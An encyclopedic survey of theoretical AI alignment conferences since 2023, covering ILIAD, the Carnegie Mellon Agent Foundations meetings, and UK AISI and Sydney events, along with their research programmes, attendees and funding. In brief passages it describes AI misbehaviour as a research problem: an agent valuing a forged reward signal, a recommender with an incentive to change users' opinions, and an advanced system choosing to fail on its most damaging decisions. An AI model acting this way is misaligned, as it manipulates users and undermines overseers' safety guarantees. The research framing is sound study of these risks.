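# Conferences and workshops for mathematical and theoretical AI alignment since 2023

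## The meetings and the research they serve

Since 2023, researchers who approach AI alignment through mathematics and theory have had a handful of dedicated meetings. The largest is ILIAD, a yearly conference at Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, California. It began in 2024, and its second and third editions were called ODYSSEY and AENEID. The Agent Foundations conferences are smaller and have been held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh since 2025. A non-profit called The Iliad Project now runs both series. The non-profit is usually called just Iliad; the conference's name is written in capitals but is not an acronym. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Sydney each announced a meeting on related topics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, ran workshops from 2012 that were a predecessor to all of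 these meetings.

### What a theory of alignment studies

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an aligned system as one that reliably acts in accordance with the values of one or more people. But nobody has an account of "human values" precise enough to build into a machine. A common response is to substitute preferences for values and use the mathematics of rational choice and statistical decision theory.

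Much alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test how it behaves and change the training. Theoretical research starts with a mathematical description of a learner or an agent and works out what must hold for any system that fits the description. One participant argued for this approach in *What’s next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a late-2023 dialogue between three researchers. The participant said that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve an agent that pursues goals people do not want, that existing formal theories of agency help little with those scenarios, and that better theories look attainable. *Some summaries of agent foundations work*, from the same year, names reinforcement learning and game theory as the theories that fall short. The participant expected dispute only over whether better theories are attainable, and argued that few people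 have spent much time trying and little evidence has built up that it cannot be done. This is a reason to try, but it does not show how likely success is.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an account of her research programme as of 2023, Vanessa Kosoy argues that alignment is a small target, so a system with significant features that its builders cannot explain will probably miss it. Other theorists expect less of mathematics. *My research agenda in agent foundations* uses proofs to understand how systems behave and does not aim to build a provably safe AI. It also says that one more person would do more good by slowing down AI development than by joining the field.

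People also disagree about how closely the theory should stay tied to alignment. One reader of the 2023 dialogue compared the field to climate science, where people who joined to reduce the harm from climate change spend their days working out how the climate behaves. On that view, the daily questions are how having goals works, how stable goals are and whether one can redirect them. A participant in the dialogue worried instead that someone could become absorbed in puzzles about agency and never connect them to AI risk.

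### The research programmes

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research, meant to help with alignment, into what agents are and how they reason, make decisions and hold goals. The name can refer narrowly to the work on decision theory and logic associated with MIRI, or broadly to almost any formal study of agency. The 2023 dialogue uses the broad sense. Kosoy considers an agent intelligent if it forms sophisticated models of its surroundings, uses them to make plans, and carries out those plans in pursuit of particular goals. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can express, updates on its observations by Bayes' rule, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

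No physical machine could run AIXI, and much of agent foundations concerns what could replace it. The Alignment Forum's page on *Agent Foundations* lists questions such as how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full, and how it can reason without knowing everything its beliefs imply. Kosoy addressed the first question in Sydney in late 2025, in lectures whose abstracts appear in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. She points out that almost every real phenomenon lies outside the set of hypotheses a given learner can entertain. One standard remedy is to choose the hypothesis in the set with the smallest error. Kosoy instead uses imprecise probability, which lets an agent work with a whole set of probability distributions, committing to some regularities while leaving the rest open. In another lecture she criticized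 AIXI's goals, which concern only the agent's own actions and percepts, so that a forged reward signal would serve the agent as well as a real one. She argues that alignment needs goals that refer to the world itself.

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, uses algebraic geometry to study Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Classical statistics assumes that one setting of the parameters fits best and that the fit gets worse in every direction away from it. Neural networks are called singular because they violate this assumption, since many settings compute the same function. A simple example is a model that predicts y = abx, with parameters a and b, when the true relation is y = 0. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so the best settings form two crossing lines. Watanabe showed that the geometry of such a set controls how well the model generalises.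 With n data points, a Bayesian learner's expected error falls roughly as λ/n, where λ is called the learning coefficient. In a classical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be much smaller. In the example it is 1/2, where the classical value would be 1. Alignment researchers hope to use λ and related quantities to detect what structure a network acquires as it trains. Simon Pepin Lehalleur acknowledges in his Sydney abstract that the theory alone does not explain how computational structure shows up in the geometry, and he treats this as a central open problem.

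Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield pioneered, describes a process by the smallest set of internal states needed to predict it. Two histories belong to the same state if they give the same odds for everything that may follow. A fair coin needs only one state, because past tosses don't help predict the next, while a strict alternation of 0 and 1 needs two. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, so the theory suggests what the models should track internally. The ILIAD homepage, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, links the topic to a post arguing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, represent an observer's changing probabilities over these hidden states.

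Causal incentives is the approach of a working group of the same name, with members at institutions including Google DeepMind, Oxford and Imperial College London. Its researchers draw an agent's situation as a causal graph, with nodes for the agent's decisions, its goals and other relevant variables, and use the arrows between them to work out the agent's incentives. Suppose a recommender system is rewarded for clicks. If a path of arrows runs from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to the clicks, the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) sets out a framework of causal concepts that includes control incentives like this one, as well as intent, harm, deception and goal-directedness.

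Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, each attacks the weak points in the other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose, and theorists want to know when that is true. Complexity theorists study a closely related question in interactive proofs, where a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with far more. Shafi Goldwasser lectured in Sydney on using such proofs to verify the outputs of language models, among other things. Debate first appeared in ILIAD's published list of topics in *Announcing ILIAD2*, for the 2025 conference. The list in *Announcing ILIAD*, a year earlier, named only the other four programmes and left room for more.

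### Why the work lacked a venue

Much of this research developed outside academic publishing. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, trace the early work to MIRI, the public discussion site LessWrong, and its more specialised companion, the Alignment Forum. After the boom in deep learning, far more alignment work came from industry laboratories and machine-learning conferences. This newer work leans heavily towards near-term concerns and ideas that researchers can study experimentally. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel think this focus is partly justified, since capable models now exist and testing them is extremely useful. But conceptual, abstract and long-term work stayed on the forums or in private conversation, without a good way to attract expert criticism. They wrote in April 2025 that alignment had nothing like an academic journal.

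The separation bred some mutual contempt. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, academics complain that alignment researchers reinvent old results and ignore prior literature, while alignment researchers find academia slow, credentialist and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel see substantial truth in many of the complaints on both sides but think the complaints are often misdirected.

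It also made recruitment harder. A participant in the 2023 dialogue knew of no introduction to the subject that looked legitimate enough for an academic to justify a project on it. A newcomer from another field could also lose a lot of work to a mistake that any regular reader of the forums would catch. The dialogue's example is assuming that a trained model's goal must be the signal used to train it.

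Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel were arguing for a publication of their own, so their account of the gap deserves some checking, and the gap is uneven. Carey and colleagues presented a tutorial on causal incentives in July 2023 at UAI, an established conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. A commenter on the 2023 dialogue had spoken that summer at an alignment workshop within ALIFE, a conference on artificial life. Answering a reader's question about scope, Riedel wrote that the Proceedings would generally avoid topics that good journals already cover, and gave almost all of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) as an example. The gap is most plausible for agent foundations and for conceptual work that falls outside existing disciplines.

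Empirical researchers may pass over this work for reasons besides taste. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, a general alignment meeting, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how theory could become more useful to them and argued that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical machine learning. If he is right, a separate venue gives theorists better critics of their mathematics but does not by itself connect their work to empirical research.

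### The meetings by date

| Date | Meeting | Host and place |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, month unknown | Agent Foundations conference | Unknown |
| 28 August–3 September 2024 | ILIAD | Lighthaven, Berkeley |
| 3–7 March 2025 | Agent Foundations 2025 | Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh |
| 25–29 August 2025 | ODYSSEY (second ILIAD) | Lighthaven, Berkeley |
| 29–31 October 2025 (as announced) | Alignment Conference | UK AI Security Institute, central London |
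| 3 November–12 December 2025 | Focus period, "Mathematical Science of AI Safety" | Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, University of Sydney |
| 2–6 March 2026 (as announced) | Agent Foundations 2026 | Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh |
| 3–7 August 2026 (as announced) | AENEID (third ILIAD) | Lighthaven, Berkeley |

The evidence for the 2023 meeting is indirect. A reader commenting on *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, the call for applications to the 2025 conference, wrote that "the 2023 conference was great". Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, call the 2026 meeting the third in the series, which implies exactly one meeting before 2025. Neither source gives the month or town of the 2023 meeting. *Apply now for the DevInterp 2023 Fall Summit* advertised another conference that year, on singular learning theory and its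 uses in alignment, at Wytham Abbey, Oxford, from 5 to 12 November. It was a sequel to a summit earlier in the year, and nothing connects it to the Agent Foundations series.

In July 2025 the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project, a research programme whose partners include Canada's counterpart institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, put the fund at £15 million and invited specialists in software verification and formal proof to the accompanying London conference, which was invitation-only. Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson organised the Sydney focus period, a six-week programme of seminars and question sessions.

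The dates for the three entries marked "as announced" come from notices the organisers published beforehand. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* is the source for the most recent entry. No call for a further meeting in either series had surfaced by early October 2026.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of the public record of these meetings comes from the people who ran them. Announcements and calls for papers are better evidence of what the organisers wanted than of what happened. Schedules and lists of confirmed attendees are more reliable on what happened, although some confirmed attendees may not have come, and a schedule may omit sessions that participants arranged themselves. Readers can judge the work directly from the papers in the Proceedings of ILIAD, and the editors tentatively planned to print a reviewer's summary beside each paper in the second issue. But the Proceedings accept work that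 has already appeared elsewhere, so the conference may not have contributed to a given paper. The most direct evidence that a meeting changed what somebody did is an acknowledgement in a paper or a participant's account of how a collaboration began. People seldom write up meetings that led to nothing, though, and the collaborators might have met anyway. The long-term influence of MIRI's workshops is easier to judge, because their results have had about a decade to be used or forgotten.

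## What the organisers said the meetings were for

The ILIAD organisers gave their fullest account of what the field needed in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue that Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott published in November 2023. Seven months later, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel signed *Announcing ILIAD*. The three agreed at the outset of the dialogue to assume that the research was valuable, so they argued only briefly for doing it. The dialogue was not a plan for a conference, but several features of the first ILIAD correspond to things they had asked for in it.

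### A range of specific bets

All three wanted the field to back many different research programmes. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods, which he called pockets of deep expertise. Outsiders struggle to recognise these pockets, because a group that has solved three parts of a problem may be stuck on the fourth and have no finished answer to show, and because some people who claim deep expertise are frauds or on the wrong track. He estimated, without giving evidence, that 90 to 95 per cent of academic science is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad, and he called this estimate conservative. Since pockets vary so much in value, he wanted alignment researchers to think like venture capitalists and spread their bets over many highly specific projects.

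When choosing projects, Gietelink Oldenziel looks for researchers who really care about alignment, believe that it needs theory as well as experiments, and accept that large language models matter. These criteria for a researcher's outlook would exclude someone who merely relabels an old interest as "alignment", but they don't distinguish productive areas of research from unproductive ones.

Ammann wanted variety for a different reason. Every scientific approach leaves out some detail, and nobody knows in advance which details about agency are safe to leave out, so she wanted researchers to study agency from several angles and compare what they found. She wanted the field to be broad in its methods and assumptions, fairly narrow in its questions, and in close contact with applied work such as interpretability and model testing. Gietelink Oldenziel's pockets could in principle succeed in isolation,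 but Ammann's comparisons only work if people from different approaches talk to each other. She said the field needed places for this.

### Bringing in senior academics

Ammann asked what the others would do with $500,000 and two capable full-time staff. MacDermott proposed reversing the roles in MATS, a programme in which established alignment researchers mentor newcomers, because he did not expect a senior academic from another field to attend anything like it. A junior person who had read widely about alignment, but had no mentor, would work as a research assistant to an experienced researcher in a field such as information theory or complexity science. The two would look for a connection between that field and alignment, which might lead to a new research agenda. He first called the idea "Anti-MATS" but changed the name to "Reverse MATS" when readers took it for an attack on the programme.

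Ammann agreed about the problem but doubted that junior researchers should be the main solution. She was more concerned with how senior academics would hear about such a scheme and why they would join. She thought organisers would need workshops, conferences and personal networks to find them, because they could not rely on open applications. This is the closest the dialogue comes to an argument for holding a conference.

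MacDermott expected organisers to approach people one at a time, starting with academics who worked in a neighbouring subject or already had some interest in alignment. He thought both had been true of Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, and that a cold pitch would be much harder. Gietelink Oldenziel added that ideas persuade academics and money does not. He said academics have to believe that a problem is tractable and interesting, and above all that they can attack it with the methods they have spent years learning. He liked MacDermott's suggestion of a course on agent foundations, which could show academics that conceptual work on alignment has substance. He cited Euclid's geometry as a precedent, which he thought had almost no direct applications but showed Descartes, Newton and others what theoretical progress looks like.

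### Whether to start from alignment

MacDermott's main question was whether agent foundations should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like an ordinary academic field. The three did not settle it, and readers discussed the related question of where research should start. Ammann had said that newcomers need a strong enough signal from AI risk to guide their choice of questions, since some ways of studying agency are more relevant to alignment than others. MacDermott agreed and suggested explaining the basic problems of alignment to newcomers, then letting them decide whether studying agency was a good way to work on those problems.

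A reader who posts as aysja disagreed in the comments on the dialogue. aysja thought the field needed more people puzzling over agency, relative to the number working backwards from a particular alignment goal. Nobody yet knows which concepts describe agency well, aysja argued, and someone who starts from an end goal has already assumed some of them. Too much emphasis on particular alignment problems could also make everyone think alike, when the field needs riskier and more varied conceptual bets. Researchers who narrow the search too early may also miss surprising empirical facts about agency. aysja cited Shannon, Darwin and Faraday as scientists whose open-ended exploration laid the groundwork for later theories, and objected to requiring all research to have clear feedback and a clear path to impact. aysja thought this requirement would be reasonable once the field had more of a foundation,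 but that before then it could produce the same predictably irrelevant work that Gietelink Oldenziel had complained about.

The three can't easily dismiss the point about thinking alike, because it follows from their own argument for making several different bets. The historical examples are weaker, since people remember the explorers who found something and forget those who didn't.

The reader who compared the field to climate science drew a sharper line between the two subjects. This reader thought researchers in agent foundations should not try to answer directly how to make AI beneficial, just as a climate journal would not reject a paper for having no clear use in reducing climate change. The reader described research as two loops. In the outer loop, a scientist picks a problem because the answer might help, and keeps checking that belief. The inner loop is the daily work of understanding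 the problem itself. The reader said that questions about what humans' goals are, or how to get an AI system to imitate a person, belong to another field, and that the two fields should communicate constantly.

The outer loop does much the same job as Ammann's signal from AI risk, so the two mostly disagree about how often a researcher should consult it. The analogy with climate science is imperfect, because climate scientists can measure the climate and use the measurements to correct errors in the inner loop. Another reader compared agent foundations to non-Euclidean geometry, as the study of a strange world where agents know their own source code and perfect predictors exist. That reader was not sure the work needed a tie to AI risk. Someone replied that only some of the research makes these assumptions, and that a major goal is to do without them.

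In a 2025 essay, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, defended research without experiments. He wants to understand something in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks existing models do not display what he is trying to understand. He believes he already has enough information about agents but does not understand it. He compares his position to that of Alan Turing, who had plenty of experience with computing but, Altair suspects, did not need experiments for his 1936 paper.

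A critic of the essay saw no reason to trust a theory of agency on the first dangerous AI systems if it applies neither to humans, who are at least partly agents, nor to current AI models, which anyone can test cheaply. The critic also suspected that few concepts have as neat a formal definition as computation, and noted that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use. Another reader answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that counting failures ignores the value of the successes. The critic's first point is the strongest because it gives theorists a test they could attempt now.

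If Altair is right, theorists mainly need to meet more theorists, but if the critic is right, they need to meet people who train and test models. Rohin Shah's advice at the London Alignment Workshop in 2026 supports the critic's view. He suggested that theory has most impact when it makes testable predictions on topics that practitioners care about and accounts for the compute required.

### How ILIAD's design followed from its aims

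Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in *Announcing ILIAD* that the theme was ecumenical and the goal was "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment". Alignment researchers use "True Name" for a mathematical definition that still captures what people meant by a concept even when a powerful system optimises for that definition. For example, test scores are not the True Name of education, because a school under enough pressure can raise them without teaching anyone more.

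Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel combined organised sessions with an unconference, in which participants propose and lead sessions themselves. They believed that an unconference would best release the creative energy of everyone there, and wanted participants to have as much freedom as possible over how they spent their time. They recognised that some people would find this much freedom frightening, and told them to expect plenty of organised sessions, including five workshop tracks.

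Four of the tracks each covered one research programme. Paul Riechers led the track on computational mechanics, Jesse Hoogland led singular learning theory, Tom Everitt led causal incentives and Daniel Hermann led agent foundations. The agent foundations track would use economics, logic, game theory and other tools to study how agents reason, cooperate, believe and desire. John Wentworth's track was titled "How It All Fits Together" and covered where the field was coming from and where it was going.

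These tracks closely fit the 2023 dialogue, though the announcement does not explicitly use it to justify them. Each of the four put a specialist in charge of a specific bet, while Wentworth's track and the open sessions gave people working on different approaches a chance to meet. Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel expected some people to be interested in every track and others in one, two or none, so a specialist in singular learning theory could still spend the whole conference with other specialists.

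For 2025 the organisers moved further towards an unconference format. *Announcing ILIAD2* described "participant-led programming" and named no tracks or track leaders. The organisers no longer mentioned True Names, but they kept the plainer aim of building scientific foundations for alignment. They also took back control of part of the programme by adding featured talks, which they would invite authors to give if their papers had been provisionally accepted.

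That change is part of a larger plan. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel argued that an initial conference followed by a journal had started or sped up several scientific fields, such as game theory and cybernetics, and they decided to do the same. They did not say which conferences they meant. A founding conference and a journal could also be signs that a field is already growing, in which case copying them would help less than the pair hoped. Their plan partly answers MacDermott's question, since they borrow peer review from academia and try to keep the speed and openness of an internet forum.

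The organisers barely changed the stated purpose for the third conference. In *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* they repeated the format and topics, and referred applicants to the 2024 schedule for an idea of what might happen. The bigger change was a three-week taught course at Lighthaven, starting the Monday after the conference, which they advertised in *Announcing: Iliad’s Fall 2026 Programs*.

The course, called the Iliad Intensive, first ran in London in April 2026. Iliad described it as four weeks of daily modules, from singular learning theory to debate, mainly for people with a background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It therefore differed from the course that Gietelink Oldenziel had discussed in 2023, which was meant to win over established academics. Iliad kept the venture capitalist's approach and now hoped to start organisations too, by incubating new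 "research bets" like Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and Simplex, which applies computational mechanics to neural networks.

### A narrower purpose at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon meetings cover a much narrower subject. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists 17 possible topics, most of them in decision theory, logic and the ways an agent can model its world. One is logical counterfactuals, the problem of what an agent should suppose would follow if its fixed program gave a different output than it does. Another is ontological crises, which occur when an agent learns that the world does not contain the things its goals refer to. For example, it is unclear what a machine built to protect people's souls should do if it concludes that there are no souls. The list does not include singular learning theory, computational mechanics or debate.

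In 2025 the organisers planned talks and breakout sessions but gave no purpose beyond the topics. They invited applicants to "precommit to precommit" and "never give in to acausal blackmail", jokes that only people who knew the literature would understand. A small meeting like this seems better suited to detailed technical work among people who share a vocabulary than to the introductions Ammann had in mind for senior outsiders. A commenter asked whether the topics would relate only to existential risks, but nobody answered in the thread.

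Udell and colleagues were more explicit for 2026. They called the subject "fundamental, mathematical research into agency" and cut the list to six topics. These included logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and bounded optimality, the best an agent can do with limited computing power. They did not mention alignment. The omission may mean little, since readers of the Alignment Forum hardly needed a reminder and The Iliad Project describes its mission as foundational research in alignment theory. Still, the wording is closer to the climate-science view than to Ammann's.

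### Recruiting new people in London and Sydney

Irving said a core theme of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) conference in October 2025 was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics, software verification and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so. He thought verification specialists could secure the software that safety work depends on and put mathematical results about safety into a form that a computer can check.

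UK AISI had already organised the Alignment Project's priorities for such people, as questions for particular disciplines, and advised readers to go straight to their own. Gietelink Oldenziel had recommended much the same approach in 2023, but had no research fund to offer. Entropy made information theory far more tractable, and in *Computational Complexity Theory* UK AISI suspects that formal versions of some intuitive ideas in AI security could do the same for problems that now look hopeless. This hope resembles the search for True Names.

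UK AISI's research agenda gives an example of why existing theory needs adapting. Results in learning theory often guarantee that a system will succeed except in some small fraction ε of cases, and they treat the failures as random. If ε is one in ten thousand and the system makes a million decisions, about a hundred will go wrong. Most of these failures may do little harm if they are scattered at random. But a sufficiently advanced system might be able to fail on the decisions where failure does the most damage, which would make the same guarantee far less useful. The institute wants to fund theory that deals with such cases, and expects the results to be used alongside other evidence in a safety case.

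*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* makes the general argument for recruiting from outside the field. It estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. It also argues that a few ideas from new people might be enough, because a single new concept has often transformed a problem in theoretical computer science. That history is encouraging but selective, since other problems in the subject, such as P versus NP, have resisted decades of work by experts. The point about how few approaches researchers have tried is stronger, because a lack of success with those few is little evidence against the others.

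The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute said that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but lacked a clear entry point. A primary aim of its focus period was to work out guiding questions with experts at the forefront of AI development. Some sessions served this aim directly. Murfet chaired a discussion with Edmund Lau of the UK institute about the landscape of technical safety research, and a later session was called "Making sense of alignment agendas". Two years earlier, MacDermott had used Murfet himself as an example of an academic whom alignment researchers could bring in.

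These statements suggest what to look for when judging whether an aim was met, though they can't establish that it was. The UK institute's aim is the easiest to check, since one could count how many guests were new to safety and how many still worked on it a year later. For Sydney, one could check whether the focus period produced a list of questions and whether mathematicians took them up. The contact between approaches that ILIAD hoped for would show up as joint work by people from different programmes, but finding a True Name could take decades, and any one conference might contribute little to it.

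## Who attended and what was on the programme

### Attendance figures

The first ILIAD is the only one of these meetings with a published head count. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel put attendance at about 120 in a post they wrote nearly eight months after the meeting ended. For the later meetings, the only information on attendance found so far is the numbers organisers planned for and one vague description given afterwards.

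| Meeting | Planned size | Size given afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD, 2024 | 100+ | about 120 |
| Agent Foundations 2025 | 30–40 | none found |
| ODYSSEY, 2025 | 100+ | "100+" |
| Agent Foundations 2026 | about 35 | none found |
| AENEID, 2026 | 150–200 | none found |

The "100+" figure for ODYSSEY is probably a stock description of the series rather than a count. The organisers called it a "100+ person conference" before anyone arrived, and they kept the phrase when they put their website into the past tense afterwards, as the copy in Longterm Wiki shows. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* uses it again, a few lines below a plan for 150 to 200 people. The organisers expected AENEID to be between a quarter and two-thirds larger than the first ILIAD, but the plan doesn't show how many people came.

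The difference in size between the two series affects how many of the others a participant can meet. Someone who wants to talk to everyone at a five-day meeting needs to meet about seven new people a day if 35 attend, which is feasible, but about 24 a day if 120 attend. Most people at ILIAD will therefore have met only some of the others, depending on which sessions they chose and whom they already knew.

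### The people the organisers named

In June 2024, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel opened applications for the first ILIAD and named 11 confirmed speakers in *Announcing ILIAD*. Three were academics: the mathematician Daniel Murfet, the physicist James Crutchfield and the complex-systems researcher Fernando Rosas. Seven worked independently or at small research organisations: Lucius Bushnaq, Scott Garrabrant, Jesse Hoogland, Vanessa Kosoy, Paul Riechers, Adam Shai and John Wentworth. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind was the only speaker from a company that builds frontier models.

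The speakers on this list are spread fairly evenly across subjects. Crutchfield, Riechers and Shai work on computational mechanics, and Garrabrant, Kosoy and Wentworth on agent foundations. Murfet and Hoogland represented singular learning theory, and Everitt causal incentives. Each of the four research programmes that the organisers had advertised had at least one speaker. Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, and Rosas fit less neatly into these four.

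The organisers published two lists for ODYSSEY. In *Announcing ILIAD2*, in April 2025, they named six confirmed attendees, five of whom had been on the 2024 list. The sixth was Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work. The later list on the ODYSSEY website has 14 names, including Hilton and seven other people who were not among the 2024 speakers:

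- Andrew Critch, whose affiliation the organisers gave as Notadoctor.ai
- Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute
- Adam Goldstein
- Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher
- Daniel Polani
- Anders Sandberg, who writes about humanity's long-term future
- Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch

Eight of the 11 speakers from 2024 appear again on at least one of the two 2025 lists. Everitt, Kosoy and Rosas do not. The later list, on the website, includes only six of the 11, because Garrabrant and Crutchfield were on the April list but not this one. They may have withdrawn, or the organisers may have left them off a list that was not meant to be complete. The call for AENEID includes no names, so the comparison stops at 2025.

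The website gives affiliations for eight of the 14 people, and none of the eight worked for a developer of frontier models. ODYSSEY did include people who work with neural networks. Bushnaq was affiliated with Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Hoogland's Timaeus and Riechers and Shai's Simplex both test mathematical ideas on trained networks. Their presence could partly reassure critics who want theorists to spend more time with experimenters, although all of these experimenters had already chosen a theoretical programme.

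These lists are a poor guide to who else came. The speakers in 2024 made up about nine per cent of the participants, and organisers announce names partly to attract applicants, so they are likely to pick well-known researchers. They are also likely to invite last year's speakers again, since they know them and can expect an early answer. The eight returning names show a stable core of prominent people, but not how many of the other 110 or so participants came back or what jobs they had. An anonymous breakdown of participants by employer and field would be more useful here than a longer list of speakers, but none has been found.

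### Overlap between the two series

The organisers of the Carnegie Mellon meetings announced no speakers in their calls for applications. The best evidence of who attended in 2025 is *Research Reflections*, an essay by one participant published later that year. The participant gave a talk at Carnegie Mellon and discussed it there with Garrabrant, and also had several discussions with Cole Wyeth. The participant had written a paper for the first ILIAD and wrote another for ODYSSEY. Garrabrant had been an announced speaker at that ILIAD and was on the April list for ODYSSEY.

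So at least two people at a meeting of 30 to 40 also had ties to ILIAD. They aren't a random sample, since both are established in agent foundations and one of them wrote the account. The essay's author counts Garrabrant among a usual circle of colleagues, along with Sam Eisenstat, who wrote a paper for ODYSSEY, and a researcher identified only as TJ. The author had also been giving roughly the same talk for a year. For this participant, the meeting was therefore partly a chance to continue existing conversations. The author and Wyeth came closer to a shared perspective through their discussions and stayed in contact.

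According to the essay, Steve Petersen was also at ODYSSEY and was excited about combining several theories of abstraction, including his own. Neither Petersen nor Eisenstat appears on the organisers' lists for that year, so those lists left out people who contributed substantial work.

### Applications and places

People came to ILIAD by at least two routes. The announced speakers had agreed to come before applications opened, so the organisers must have approached them separately, which matches MacDermott's advice on recruiting senior academics. Everyone else applied through a form. Because the speakers were recruited separately, the open call mainly measured interest among people who already read the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, or knew someone who did.

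In 2024, an organiser told someone who had not received an invitation, in the comments on *Announcing ILIAD*, that there were "many more applications than we have spots" and that this had forced tough choices. The organisers gave no figures, so the acceptance rate is unknown, and they didn't publish selection criteria. The ODYSSEY website encouraged anyone interested in mathematical approaches to alignment to apply, but didn't explain how the organisers would choose among applicants.

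Without criteria, one can only guess at the effect of selection. Favouring people with a record in one of the advertised programmes would raise the level of technical discussion but admit fewer outsiders, and favouring promising newcomers would do the opposite. In a comment under *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, a student in Pittsburgh doubted that they had anything to contribute and asked whether the organisers wanted a more professional atmosphere. The person who replied encouraged the student to apply through the same form as everyone else, but promised nothing because space was limited. There are about 35 places, so each student the organisers admit noticeably reduces the number left for specialists.

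The timetable could also affect who came. Applicants had 25 days to respond to the first ILIAD announcement and about two months for ODYSSEY. The conference followed the deadline by 12 weeks for ODYSSEY, about five for Agent Foundations 2025, seven for Agent Foundations 2026 and under five for AENEID. Applicants had less notice than this because they would not usually know the result on the day of the deadline. A few weeks may be too short for a lecturer who must arrange cover for classes or someone who needs a visa to enter the United States, though a researcher who lives in Berkeley can manage. The organisers eased this a little in 2024 by telling a reader that they planned to review applications after the deadline but would not advise waiting until then.

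Applicants apparently did not need a finished paper to be admitted. Applicants to ODYSSEY could indicate on the form that they wanted to submit one, but the soft deadline for papers was 25 June, more than three weeks after applications closed. At Carnegie Mellon in 2025, applications closed on 26 January and papers were due on 17 February. The organisers there strongly encouraged papers, and they confirmed to readers that people could propose talks through the submission form and that authors could still submit their papers elsewhere. This arrangement suits people with unfinished ideas, but the organisers probably had to judge many applicants on promise or reputation instead of a manuscript.

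### Costs and funding

All three ILIAD conferences offered free tickets. The organisers also offered help with travel and accommodation to people who needed it, though from 2025 they warned that they might not be able to help everyone who asked. In 2024 they expected Lighthaven to house 60 per cent of participants, in shared rooms, according to *Announcing ILIAD*. If that share held for the eventual 120 participants, about 72 could sleep at the venue.

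Free entry helps independent researchers most, because they have no employer to pay a registration fee. Travel can cost far more than a ticket, so financial support mattered more than free entry to people outside California. But that support is uncertain, so someone who cannot afford the trip has to apply without knowing whether they could accept a place. Shared rooms keep costs down and give people more time to talk, but they may put off senior academics used to hotels. These effects are plausible but unmeasured. The organisers have not said how many people asked for support, how many received it or how many turned down a place because of money.

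The 2025 meeting at Carnegie Mellon was less generous. Entry was free and the organisers provided lunch, dinner and snacks every day, but they said in *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* that they could not offer accommodation or travel support. This favours people who live in Pittsburgh, have a travel budget or can pay for a week away themselves. It is a particular problem for agent foundations because much of the work takes place outside universities. The meeting still attracted people committed enough to come without support, and a small group like that may suit detailed technical work. Udell and colleagues did not mention costs or support in their 2026 announcement, so it is unclear whether the policy changed.

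Participants paid no entry fee, so the venue, food and support needed other funding. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a $200,000 grant for ODYSSEY to Epistea, a non-profit based in Prague. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advised the foundation, recommended the grant. It equals $2,000 each for 100 participants, or about $1,670 each for 120. These figures are not the cost per person, because the conference may have had other donors and the grant may have covered work before and after it. No similar record has been found for the other meetings.

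Open Philanthropy classified the grant as capacity building for work on global catastrophic risks. That category suits a conference meant to enlarge and strengthen a field, and a funder with this aim would not necessarily expect particular results. It also helps explain the free admission, because a fee would exclude some of the people the grant was meant to help. However, a conference that charges no fees can be only as large as its donors allow.

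### What participants did

The organisers called the first ILIAD a five-day conference but gave dates from 28 August to 3 September, which is seven days. They did not explain the difference in the announcement. Some of the seven days may have been for arrival, departure or rest, or for sessions that participants organised themselves.

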